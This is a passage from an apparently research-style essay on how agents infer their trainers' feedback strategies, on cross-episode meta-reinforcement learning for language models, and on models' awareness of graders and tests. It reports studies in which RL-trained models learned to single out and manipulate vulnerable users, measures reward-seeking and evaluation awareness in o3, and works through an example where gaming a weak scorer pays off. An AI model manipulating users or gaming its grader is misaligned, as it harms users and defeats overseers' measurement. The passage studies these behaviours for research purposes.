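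In their model, θ is the behaviour the trainer wants, and φ is a pair of numbers, μ₊ and μ₋. These are the probabilities that the trainer stays silent after an action that seems correct and after one that seems incorrect. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, so

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct})=(1-\epsilon)\mu_++\epsilon\mu_-$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{incorrect})=\epsilon\mu_++(1-\epsilon)\mu_-$$

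If a trainer mostly rewards, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, silence follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones, so it is strong evidence of a mistake. If the trainer mostly punishes, the two percentages swap. A balanced trainer is equally likely to be silent in both cases, so silence carries no information.

SABL, the simpler of the two programs, needs the trainer's strategy as an input, while I-SABL infers it. I-SABL first learns the right action in some situations from explicit rewards and punishments. It can then check whether this trainer tends to be silent after right actions or after wrong ones, and interpret silence in other situations accordingly.

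Volunteers used these and other programs to train an on-screen dog to run towards a rat, which could appear in 12 places. Across 227 training sessions, trainers mostly rewarded in 125, balanced reward and punishment in 93, mostly punished in 6, and rarely responded in 3. Only 26 people finished training a dog in the study that compared the two programs directly. In that study, I-SABL learned the whole behaviour in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%, because SABL assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored silence. The two programs were about equally fast at getting half or three quarters of the behaviour right. The gap opened only later, as we would expect if I-SABL first needed evidence about its trainer.

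Loftin and colleagues also tested the programs with simulated trainers in a grid world with 192 possible target behaviours. The table gives the average number of steps each program took to identify the right one.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, assuming balanced | SABL, assuming reward | SABL, assuming punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44.4 | 46.7 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| Mostly reward | 68.7 | 152.8 | 65.0 | Failed in most runs |
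| Mostly punishment | 76.2 | 190.9 | Failed in most runs | 51.3 |

The possible behaviours were the same for every trainer, so the differences between rows come from φ. Assuming the opposite strategy gave very poor results, because the program treated silence after its mistakes as approval. Inferring the strategy was nearly as good as knowing it for the first two trainers and somewhat slower for the third, though the averages are imprecise.

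I-SABL assumes that φ stays the same throughout a session. Most volunteers kept to one strategy, but some did not. One adjusted the feedback to what the dog could already do, ignoring mistakes at first because the dog was new to the task and punishing them once it had "learned" the right action.

### Praise that depends on past behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this is common. People online were asked to train a virtual dog to take the shortest path to a goal without crossing some green cells. Each person saw three episodes. In the first two, the dog either walked straight through the green cells, took a safe detour, or took the best path. In the third, it always took the detour. The dog's behaviour was scripted, so any difference in feedback on the third episode had to come from what people had seen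 in the first two.

The average feedback on the first step of the detour was positive or negative depending on the dog's earlier behaviour. On a scale from −50 to 50, it was 9.8 when the dog had previously crossed the green cells, −18.3 when it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 when it had been taking the best path.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

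$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Here Q is the expected future reward after taking action a, and V is the expected future reward under the current policy. If crossing the green cells is worth 0, the detour is worth 5 and the best path is worth 10, then the detour has an advantage of 5 for a dog that usually crosses the green cells and −5 for one that usually takes the best path. The data fit this only roughly, because a dog that has been taking the detour all along should get feedback near zero for doing it again, but people scolded it.

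Their learning algorithm, COACH, uses each piece of feedback directly as an estimate of the advantage when it updates the agent's weights. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. An earlier method, TAMER, which treats feedback as a sample of a fixed reward, learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up in stages.

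COACH benefits from the fact that people's feedback depends on the learner, but it doesn't represent the trainer. Its designers built their assumption about people into its update rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) also contrasts COACH with SABL, which uses information about the individual trainer. The original COACH can learn poorly under some kinds of feedback, but Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) prove in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that a modified version converges under three kinds. So an agent can handle different trainers either by working out which one it has or by using a method that works for all of them.

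### Learning to tell trainers apart

Loftin and colleagues wrote I-SABL's model of trainers by hand, but outer training can also teach agents to distinguish between the people giving feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. In these experiments φ varied between users and the best action depended on it, so both conditions for inferring it were met.

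By contrast, the student model in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) practises on many maths and coding problems with one fixed teacher policy. It gets better at using feedback, but has no particular need to learn what kind of teacher it has.

### Why weight updates are harder to infer

The rule that updates the agent's weights is also part of the training process, so we could include it in φ. But updates usually happen between trials, when the memory resets, so all the behaviour the agent can remember comes from a single set of weights.

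Writing W for the weights during a trial and u for the update rule that produced them, we have

$$P(h\mid W,u)=P(h\mid W)$$

The agent's experience h depends on its weights, not on how it got them. Given those weights, h is equally likely under every update rule, so the trial gives no evidence about which one the trainer uses. This would still be true if the trainer used a different rule every day. The contrary trainer is easier to detect because it reacts while the agent can still remember its own actions.

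The weights themselves do depend on the update rule, but the agent can't compare them with other weights that it might have had.

One exception is when updates fall inside a trial, as in the Adaptive Agent's training. The agent's memory may then contain actions chosen by slightly older weights, and in principle the agent could notice that it used to behave differently. But if an update changed the probability of going left from 0.50 to 0.51, it would take about 15,000 choices, on average, to get 20-to-1 evidence that the probability had changed. The signal is much stronger if the memory lasts through many updates, as it might in a system that never resets. If those updates together moved the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, about eight choices would be enough.

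A trainer who remembers the agent's past behaviour can also reveal that the agent has been updated, even if the agent remembers nothing. In MacGlashan and colleagues' study, participants praised the detour only if the dog had been doing worse. If the dog had been a learner whose memory was wiped before the third episode, praise for the detour would have been evidence that it used to cross the green cells. That would be useful to know, because a trainer may praise an improvement that still isn't what they ultimately want. A curriculum that gets harder as the agent improves provides similar evidence. The agent can infer from such evidence that its behaviour has changed, but can infer little about the procedure that changed it.

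### Does an absorbed rule count as a model?

Suppose an agent has only ever met the contrary trainer. It changes sides every time and always wins after the first bet. Its weights have absorbed the trainer's rule, and we could argue that they contain a model of it. The agent bets correctly whichever side it named last, which a simple expectation about left and right would not allow. Its success also depends on the trainer following that rule, and it would fail predictably if the rule changed. We normally count a statistical model's fixed assumptions as part of the model, and the absorbed rule plays the same role.

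The argument against this is that it attributes models too easily. Richens and colleagues point out that we can assign a world model and a set of preferences even to a policy that acts completely at random, though it didn't need to learn a model to do so. The habit of changing sides has a similar problem, because an agent would acquire the same habit if the goal alternated by itself, with no trainer reacting to anything. We therefore can't tell from the habit alone whether it is a model of a trainer's reactions or of a goal that alternates by itself.

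The absorbed rule doesn't meet the middle standard set out earlier, which requires an agent to use information about its training and respond correctly when that part of training changes. The agent that chooses between playing and taking 0.8 does meet it, at least for two kinds of trainer, but it has absorbed the assumptions that there are only these two kinds and that they are equally common. Kveton and colleagues' algorithm likewise infers the distribution of tasks, but it treats the initial probability of each distribution as known "with certainty". Any level of the training process that never varies becomes a fixed assumption. It therefore makes more sense to ask which changes in the trainer an agent can detect than whether it has a model of the trainer in general. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem, which applies only to agents that adapt to many changes.

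Mathematically, inferring φ is still just inferring a bigger task, because θ and φ together form one hidden state. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) makes the teacher's policy part of the environment's transition function. An agent can therefore infer φ without representing it as belonging to a trainer. Unlike an agent that infers only θ, it learns how tasks or feedback will change, including how they will change in response to its own actions.

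### Experiments that would separate the cases

The most direct test is to keep the tasks the same and vary only the trainer. Loftin and colleagues' simulated trainers come close to this. *Human-Machine Collaboration on Generative Meta-Learning* (2026) also keeps its system fixed and changes only how often the human's feedback is right, which is 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. Results were best at 90%. An agent that inferred its trainer's reliability should do just as well at 10%, because it could reverse the feedback and be right 90% of the time. At 50%, the feedback carries no information. Equal performance at 10% and 90% would be good evidence that an agent was inferring φ, provided that it also got enough independent evidence to tell the two trainers apart.

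In the two-trainer game, an agent facing the contrary trainer wins whenever it changes sides, so it might start playing for the full reward because it has inferred the trainer's rule or just because it has been winning. A tester could separate these explanations by overriding the agent's choice so that it names the same side twice. The agent would then lose, as the contrary trainer's rule predicts. An agent that tracks φ should become more confident and keep playing, while one that relies on its winning streak should go back to the certain 0.8.

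The same trials would make a probe more informative, because φ varies between them. A researcher could train a probe to read the trainer's identity from the agent's memory, much as Humplik and colleagues trained a belief network on task labels. The probe's confidence should be about 2/3 after one consistent goal and 4/5 after two, and should rise after a forced loss as well as after a win. Comparing the agent with an untrained network would show whether its memory was merely recording the events of the trial.

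The researcher could show that the agent uses this information by changing it. When the agent faces the random trainer, writing "contrary trainer" into its memory should make it play instead of taking the 0.8, but should not change which side it chooses. If training also included an obliging trainer, who always puts the goal where the agent last bet, writing "obliging trainer" into the agent's memory should make it repeat its last choice.

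The obliging trainer would be just as useful if it appeared only in the test. An ideal agent that knew only the first two trainers would treat the first goal on the side it had last chosen as proof that the trainer was random. It would then accept 0.8 in every episode, although it could get 1 by repeating its choice. An agent that failed this way could still have a model of its trainer, but one that didn't extend to the obliging trainer. Success would suggest that the agent had learned something more general about how trainers can react to its results.

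Testing whether an agent models weight updates would require a different training setup, in which the agent's memory survives the updates and knowing about them brings reward. For example, a trainer could update the weights between episodes in half of the trials, freeze them in the other half, and signal to the agent which kind of trial it is in. At the start of each trial, the agent would predict which of two equally good actions it will choose in a later episode, and a separate reward rule would make one of those actions more common after updates. The trainer would have to reward only correct predictions and prevent the agent from earning that reward by deliberately acting as it predicted, perhaps by having a frozen copy of the agent make the predictions. If the predictions shifted in the right direction only in trials with updates, and kept doing so when the trainer changed which action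 the updates favoured and signalled the change, the system making them would be using information about how training changes the agent's behaviour.

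## What changes when the agent is a language model?

A small agent would need a specially built experiment like this to detect that its weights change. A language model may already have this information, because its training text includes descriptions of machine learning. It can also adapt across episodes, because a record of earlier attempts can stay in its context, the text it processes before producing its next output. Some researchers train language models to learn from repeated attempts, and others study what information the models have about their own training and testing.

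### A transcript is not enough

The simplest way for a language model to adapt across episodes does not change its weights. After each attempt, a program adds the attempt and its reward to the context as text, and the model tries again. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) calls this direct in-context reinforcement learning and argues that it is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. That is a problem when the examples are failures. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small language models tend to repeat a failed action when its exact wording is still in the context.

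Training can change how a model uses the record. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, applied essentially the RL² recipe to Qwen3, a family of openly available language models. Their method, ORBIT, works as follows:

1. The sampler draws one instance of a game, such as a particular Minesweeper board.
2. The model plays it for three episodes, with the full transcript of earlier episodes in its context.
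3. The reward for the trial is the number of episodes in which the model succeeds, from 0 to 3.
4. The program runs four trials on the same instance and compares their rewards.

If R is the reward for trial k, the signal for every action in that trial is

$$\hat A^{(k)}=R^{(k)}-\frac14\sum_{j=1}^{4}R^{(j)}$$

Suppose the four trials earn 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1, so training makes the actions in the first trial more likely and those in the last less likely. The actions in the first trial's failed episode also become more likely, and they may have produced the information that the other two episodes needed. The model learns from the results of its own play, whereas the transformers in Algorithm Distillation imitated other learners.

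The training games were Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, blackjack and rock-paper-scissors. Lin and colleagues then tested the model on two games it had not trained on, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The table gives the success rate in the third episode for the version with eight billion parameters.

| Test game | No extra training | Trained on single episodes | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
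| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Mastermind shows the benefit of memory most clearly. The code is three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possibilities, and the model gets only three guesses per episode. By the third episode, it can have feedback from six earlier guesses at the same code. Training on single episodes doesn't reward the model for using feedback from earlier episodes, and it made the model slightly worse.

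The evidence on exploration is weaker. After failing the maze once, the model trained with ORBIT visited an average of 4.69 new locations in its second episode, compared with 1.64 for the original model. But the model trained on single episodes visited 4.11, so most of the increase doesn't depend on assigning credit across episodes.

Larger models gained more, especially in the third episode. The 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on average over the two test games. However, Lin and colleagues compared sizes using each model's checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the highest third-episode success, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than a fixed stopping point would.

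ORBIT's prompt also tells the model that each episode resets the environment but keeps the same task, that the total number of steps is fixed, and that it should use what it learned earlier. Duan and colleagues' agent had to learn through outer training what its end-of-episode flag meant, but Qwen3 can get the same information from the prompt. Its success is therefore not evidence that it worked out the episode structure itself.

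### Learning from failure or just trying something else

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, use a similar method called LaMer, with two important differences. The model writes a short reflection after each failed episode, and the trial ends at the first success. Writing g for the discounted reward within one episode, the credit for an action at step t of episode n is

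$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

The default discount between episodes is 0.6, so actions in the first episode get 60% of the credit for a success in the second and 36% for a success in the third. The trial stops after a success, so the model gets no practice at repeating one.

The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method tested. Both started from a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. Each number is the percentage of tasks solved within the given number of attempts.

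| Environment | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

These numbers can't fall as attempts are added, and they would rise even for a model with no memory if it varied its play. If such a model had a 44.1% chance of solving any Minesweeper board on each attempt, it would solve 82.5% of boards within three attempts. Real boards differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but the rise to 74.4% doesn't by itself show that the model learns from its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer preserved more variety in the model's play than ordinary training did, which could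 explain part of the gain.

Experiments that change what the model remembers give better evidence. In Sokoban, models trained with only their reflections in memory solved 56.4% of puzzles within three attempts, compared with 34.8% for models trained with only the transcripts. This fits the finding that verbatim records of failed attempts encourage the model to repeat them, although the difference was only 3.5 points in WebShop. The Sokoban result also shows that a model can improve across episodes without inferring a hidden task, since the whole board is visible and the reflections can only help the model plan better.

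The later *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the improvement from each episode to the next. Without discounting, these improvements add up to the reward in the last episode, so early failures don't lower the total. The model plays three episodes against an opponent whose strategy it has to infer. At noughts and crosses, it succeeded 67.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% for LaMer. In a simplified form of poker, it and GiGPO both reached 65.6%, and prompting alone reached 64.8%, so the poker results provide little evidence about whether it had learned to identify opponents.

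### Finding the rule behind a series of games

In these experiments, the hidden task stays the same throughout a trial. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani et al., 2026) instead changes the task in every episode and keeps the rule that generates it fixed. In one game, the model guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. Over ten episodes, the target always comes from the same small set, such as 592, 781 and 926. In the notation of the previous section, the target is θ and the set is φ.

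Halving the range takes up to ten guesses, but a model that has worked out the set can start with 781 and need at most two. Without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash (all since superseded) often kept halving the range in later games. In some environments, telling the models the rule made them do worse. They sometimes chose the wrong part of the range, or opened a word puzzle with words the game didn't allow. A model can therefore have a correct description of its sampler and still apply that description badly.

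Mittal and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 either on whole series of ten games or on single games. The table shows its total reward for number guessing.

| Test | Trained on series | Trained on single games | No extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules used in training | 5.78 | 3.36 | 2.23 |
| A rule left out of training | 6.11 | 4.03 | 2.82 |
| Number guessing left out of training entirely | 3.57 | – | 2.97 |

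Under the new rule, the model trained on series earned 23% more in the last game than in the first. It adjusted to the changed rule using evidence from its episodes, which comes close to the middle standard for a partial model of the sampler. The result for the model trained on single games, in the last row, is much less convincing. Its reward fell by 9% from the first game to the last, so its higher total could come from playing each game better rather than from finding the rule.

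The researchers also had one model play the first few games and another continue from the same transcript. Using the model trained on series as the second player raised the later reward by 13% to 30%, compared with 0.7% to 17.4% when it was the first player. In this game, training mostly improved how the model used evidence rather than how it searched for it.

### What reading adds

A gridworld agent can learn about its sampler only from its episodes. A language model has also read about reinforcement learning, benchmarks and graders (the programs or models that score its output), so it can represent parts of training that no episode reveals. For example, a trial gives an agent no evidence about its update rule, but a language model starts the trial with a different kind of evidence in its weights, such as what it learned from a textbook on gradient descent.

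However, the model mostly gets general information, in Carlsmith's sense, from reading. The text can describe how developers usually train such systems, but it can rarely describe the current training run. The model still has to connect what it has read with its own situation.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether information from text about graders affects what a model does. They took two copies of a model and fine-tuned them on invented articles and textbooks with opposite content. For one copy, the documents described graders that reward a certain coding style, f, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the alternative. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

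$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers }f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the alternative})$$

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The comparison sets the grader against another authority because a model might otherwise follow the grader's taste, assuming that users share it.

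They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 taken before any safety training. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. The late checkpoint's honesty in two tests also depended much more on whether the documents had said that graders reward honesty. As a check, they compared an open model with a copy that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in scoring. The gap was 33 points for the original and 86 for the copy.

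These models changed their behaviour after reading about a grader that had never scored them in an episode. On the five-grade scale, this counts as using information about the reward rule, and it comes close to prediction under change. The experiment doesn't show what the checkpoints believed before the researchers changed their beliefs, or whether those earlier beliefs were accurate.

The test worked less well with the claims in the prompt. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), this version did not show the expected increase in reward-seeking between the early and late checkpoints. The late checkpoint's reasoning included the suspicion that the claims were a trap. The paper's preferred explanation is that reward-seeking did increase but the suspicion hid it. This is plausible but hard to confirm from the same data.

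### Recognising a test

Researchers have also asked models directly about their situation. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) includes questions about whether a text comes from testing or ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Needham and colleagues later identified some of the clues, such as the vocabulary of evaluations and a tool for submitting answers. *AwarenessBench* (2026) adapts the 2024 questions into 1,200 questions about telling training, evaluation and deployment apart.

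High scores on such questions are hard to interpret. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted. It notes that a model may recognise a public benchmark because it memorised it, and that scores on the 2024 dataset correlate moderately with general ability. A model may also have memorised Krueger and colleagues' dilemma.

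Models' written reasoning shows more about how such knowledge develops. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported on an experimental stretch of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, examines the same stretch more closely. In tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this training, which included no tests of this kind. The share stayed at zero in capability tests.

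Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked metagaming, their broader term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. Metagaming increased in both kinds of test, even in one where the total length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model's reasoning included speculation about hidden tests and how a scoring program might work. It was sometimes wrong about what the scoring rewarded, and it used "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably. The model could therefore reason about a grader without having determined whether its weights were about to change. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) similarly found that agents in an evaluation seemed driven mainly by understanding how its scorer worked.

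Such reasoning does not always affect behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which stated awareness had little causal effect on benchmark results, and others in which it made models refuse more often or act covertly less often. It also cites evidence that models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluations behave more safely in tests without mentioning that they might be in one. Counting how often a model mentions being tested can therefore miss knowledge that affects its behaviour.

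### Does practice across episodes add to this knowledge?

The experiments on repeated attempts measured rewards, exploration and the use of earlier episodes. They show better task inference, and in *LatentGym* some inference of the sampler's rule, but not whether the models learned anything more about graders or weight updates. The o3 results don't show this either, because they come from comparing earlier and later checkpoints of one run, which can't isolate the effect of giving credit across attempts.

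There is some reason to expect an effect when the agent is uncertain what the scorer checks. Suppose a trial consists of three different coding problems, all marked by the same scorer. An honest solution passes 30% of the time. In 20% of trials, the scorer checks only the examples in the instructions, and a shortcut that handles just those examples always passes. In the other trials, the shortcut always fails. On a single problem, the honest attempt is more likely to pass. Over three problems, honest attempts produce an expected 0.9 passes. Trying the shortcut first, and switching to honest attempts if it fails, produces 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.08.

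So credit across episodes can reward a model for testing its scorer when single-episode training would not. ORBIT gave little opportunity for this, because success meant winning the game. Even in the coding example, the model could learn to try the shortcut without representing a grader, just as the agent in the two-trainer game could infer φ without representing a trainer. But a language model already has the concept of a grader and might connect that concept with what it finds. If it did, practice on a few scorers could affect its behaviour with others, including ones it had only read about.

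Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same problems for the same number of episodes, with the record of earlier attempts in context for both. Only one copy's actions would get credit for rewards in later episodes. They could then measure each copy's grader gap with Højmark and colleagues' documents. A larger gap in the copy trained with credit across episodes would suggest that such credit makes a model use its knowledge about graders more. If the gaps were equal but that copy still adapted better to new tasks, credit across episodes would seem to have improved only task inference.

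In all these methods, credit still stops at the end of the trial, so practice across episodes gives a language model no more incentive to represent its own weight updates than it gave Duan and colleagues' maze agent. The model would still have to learn about those updates mainly from text.
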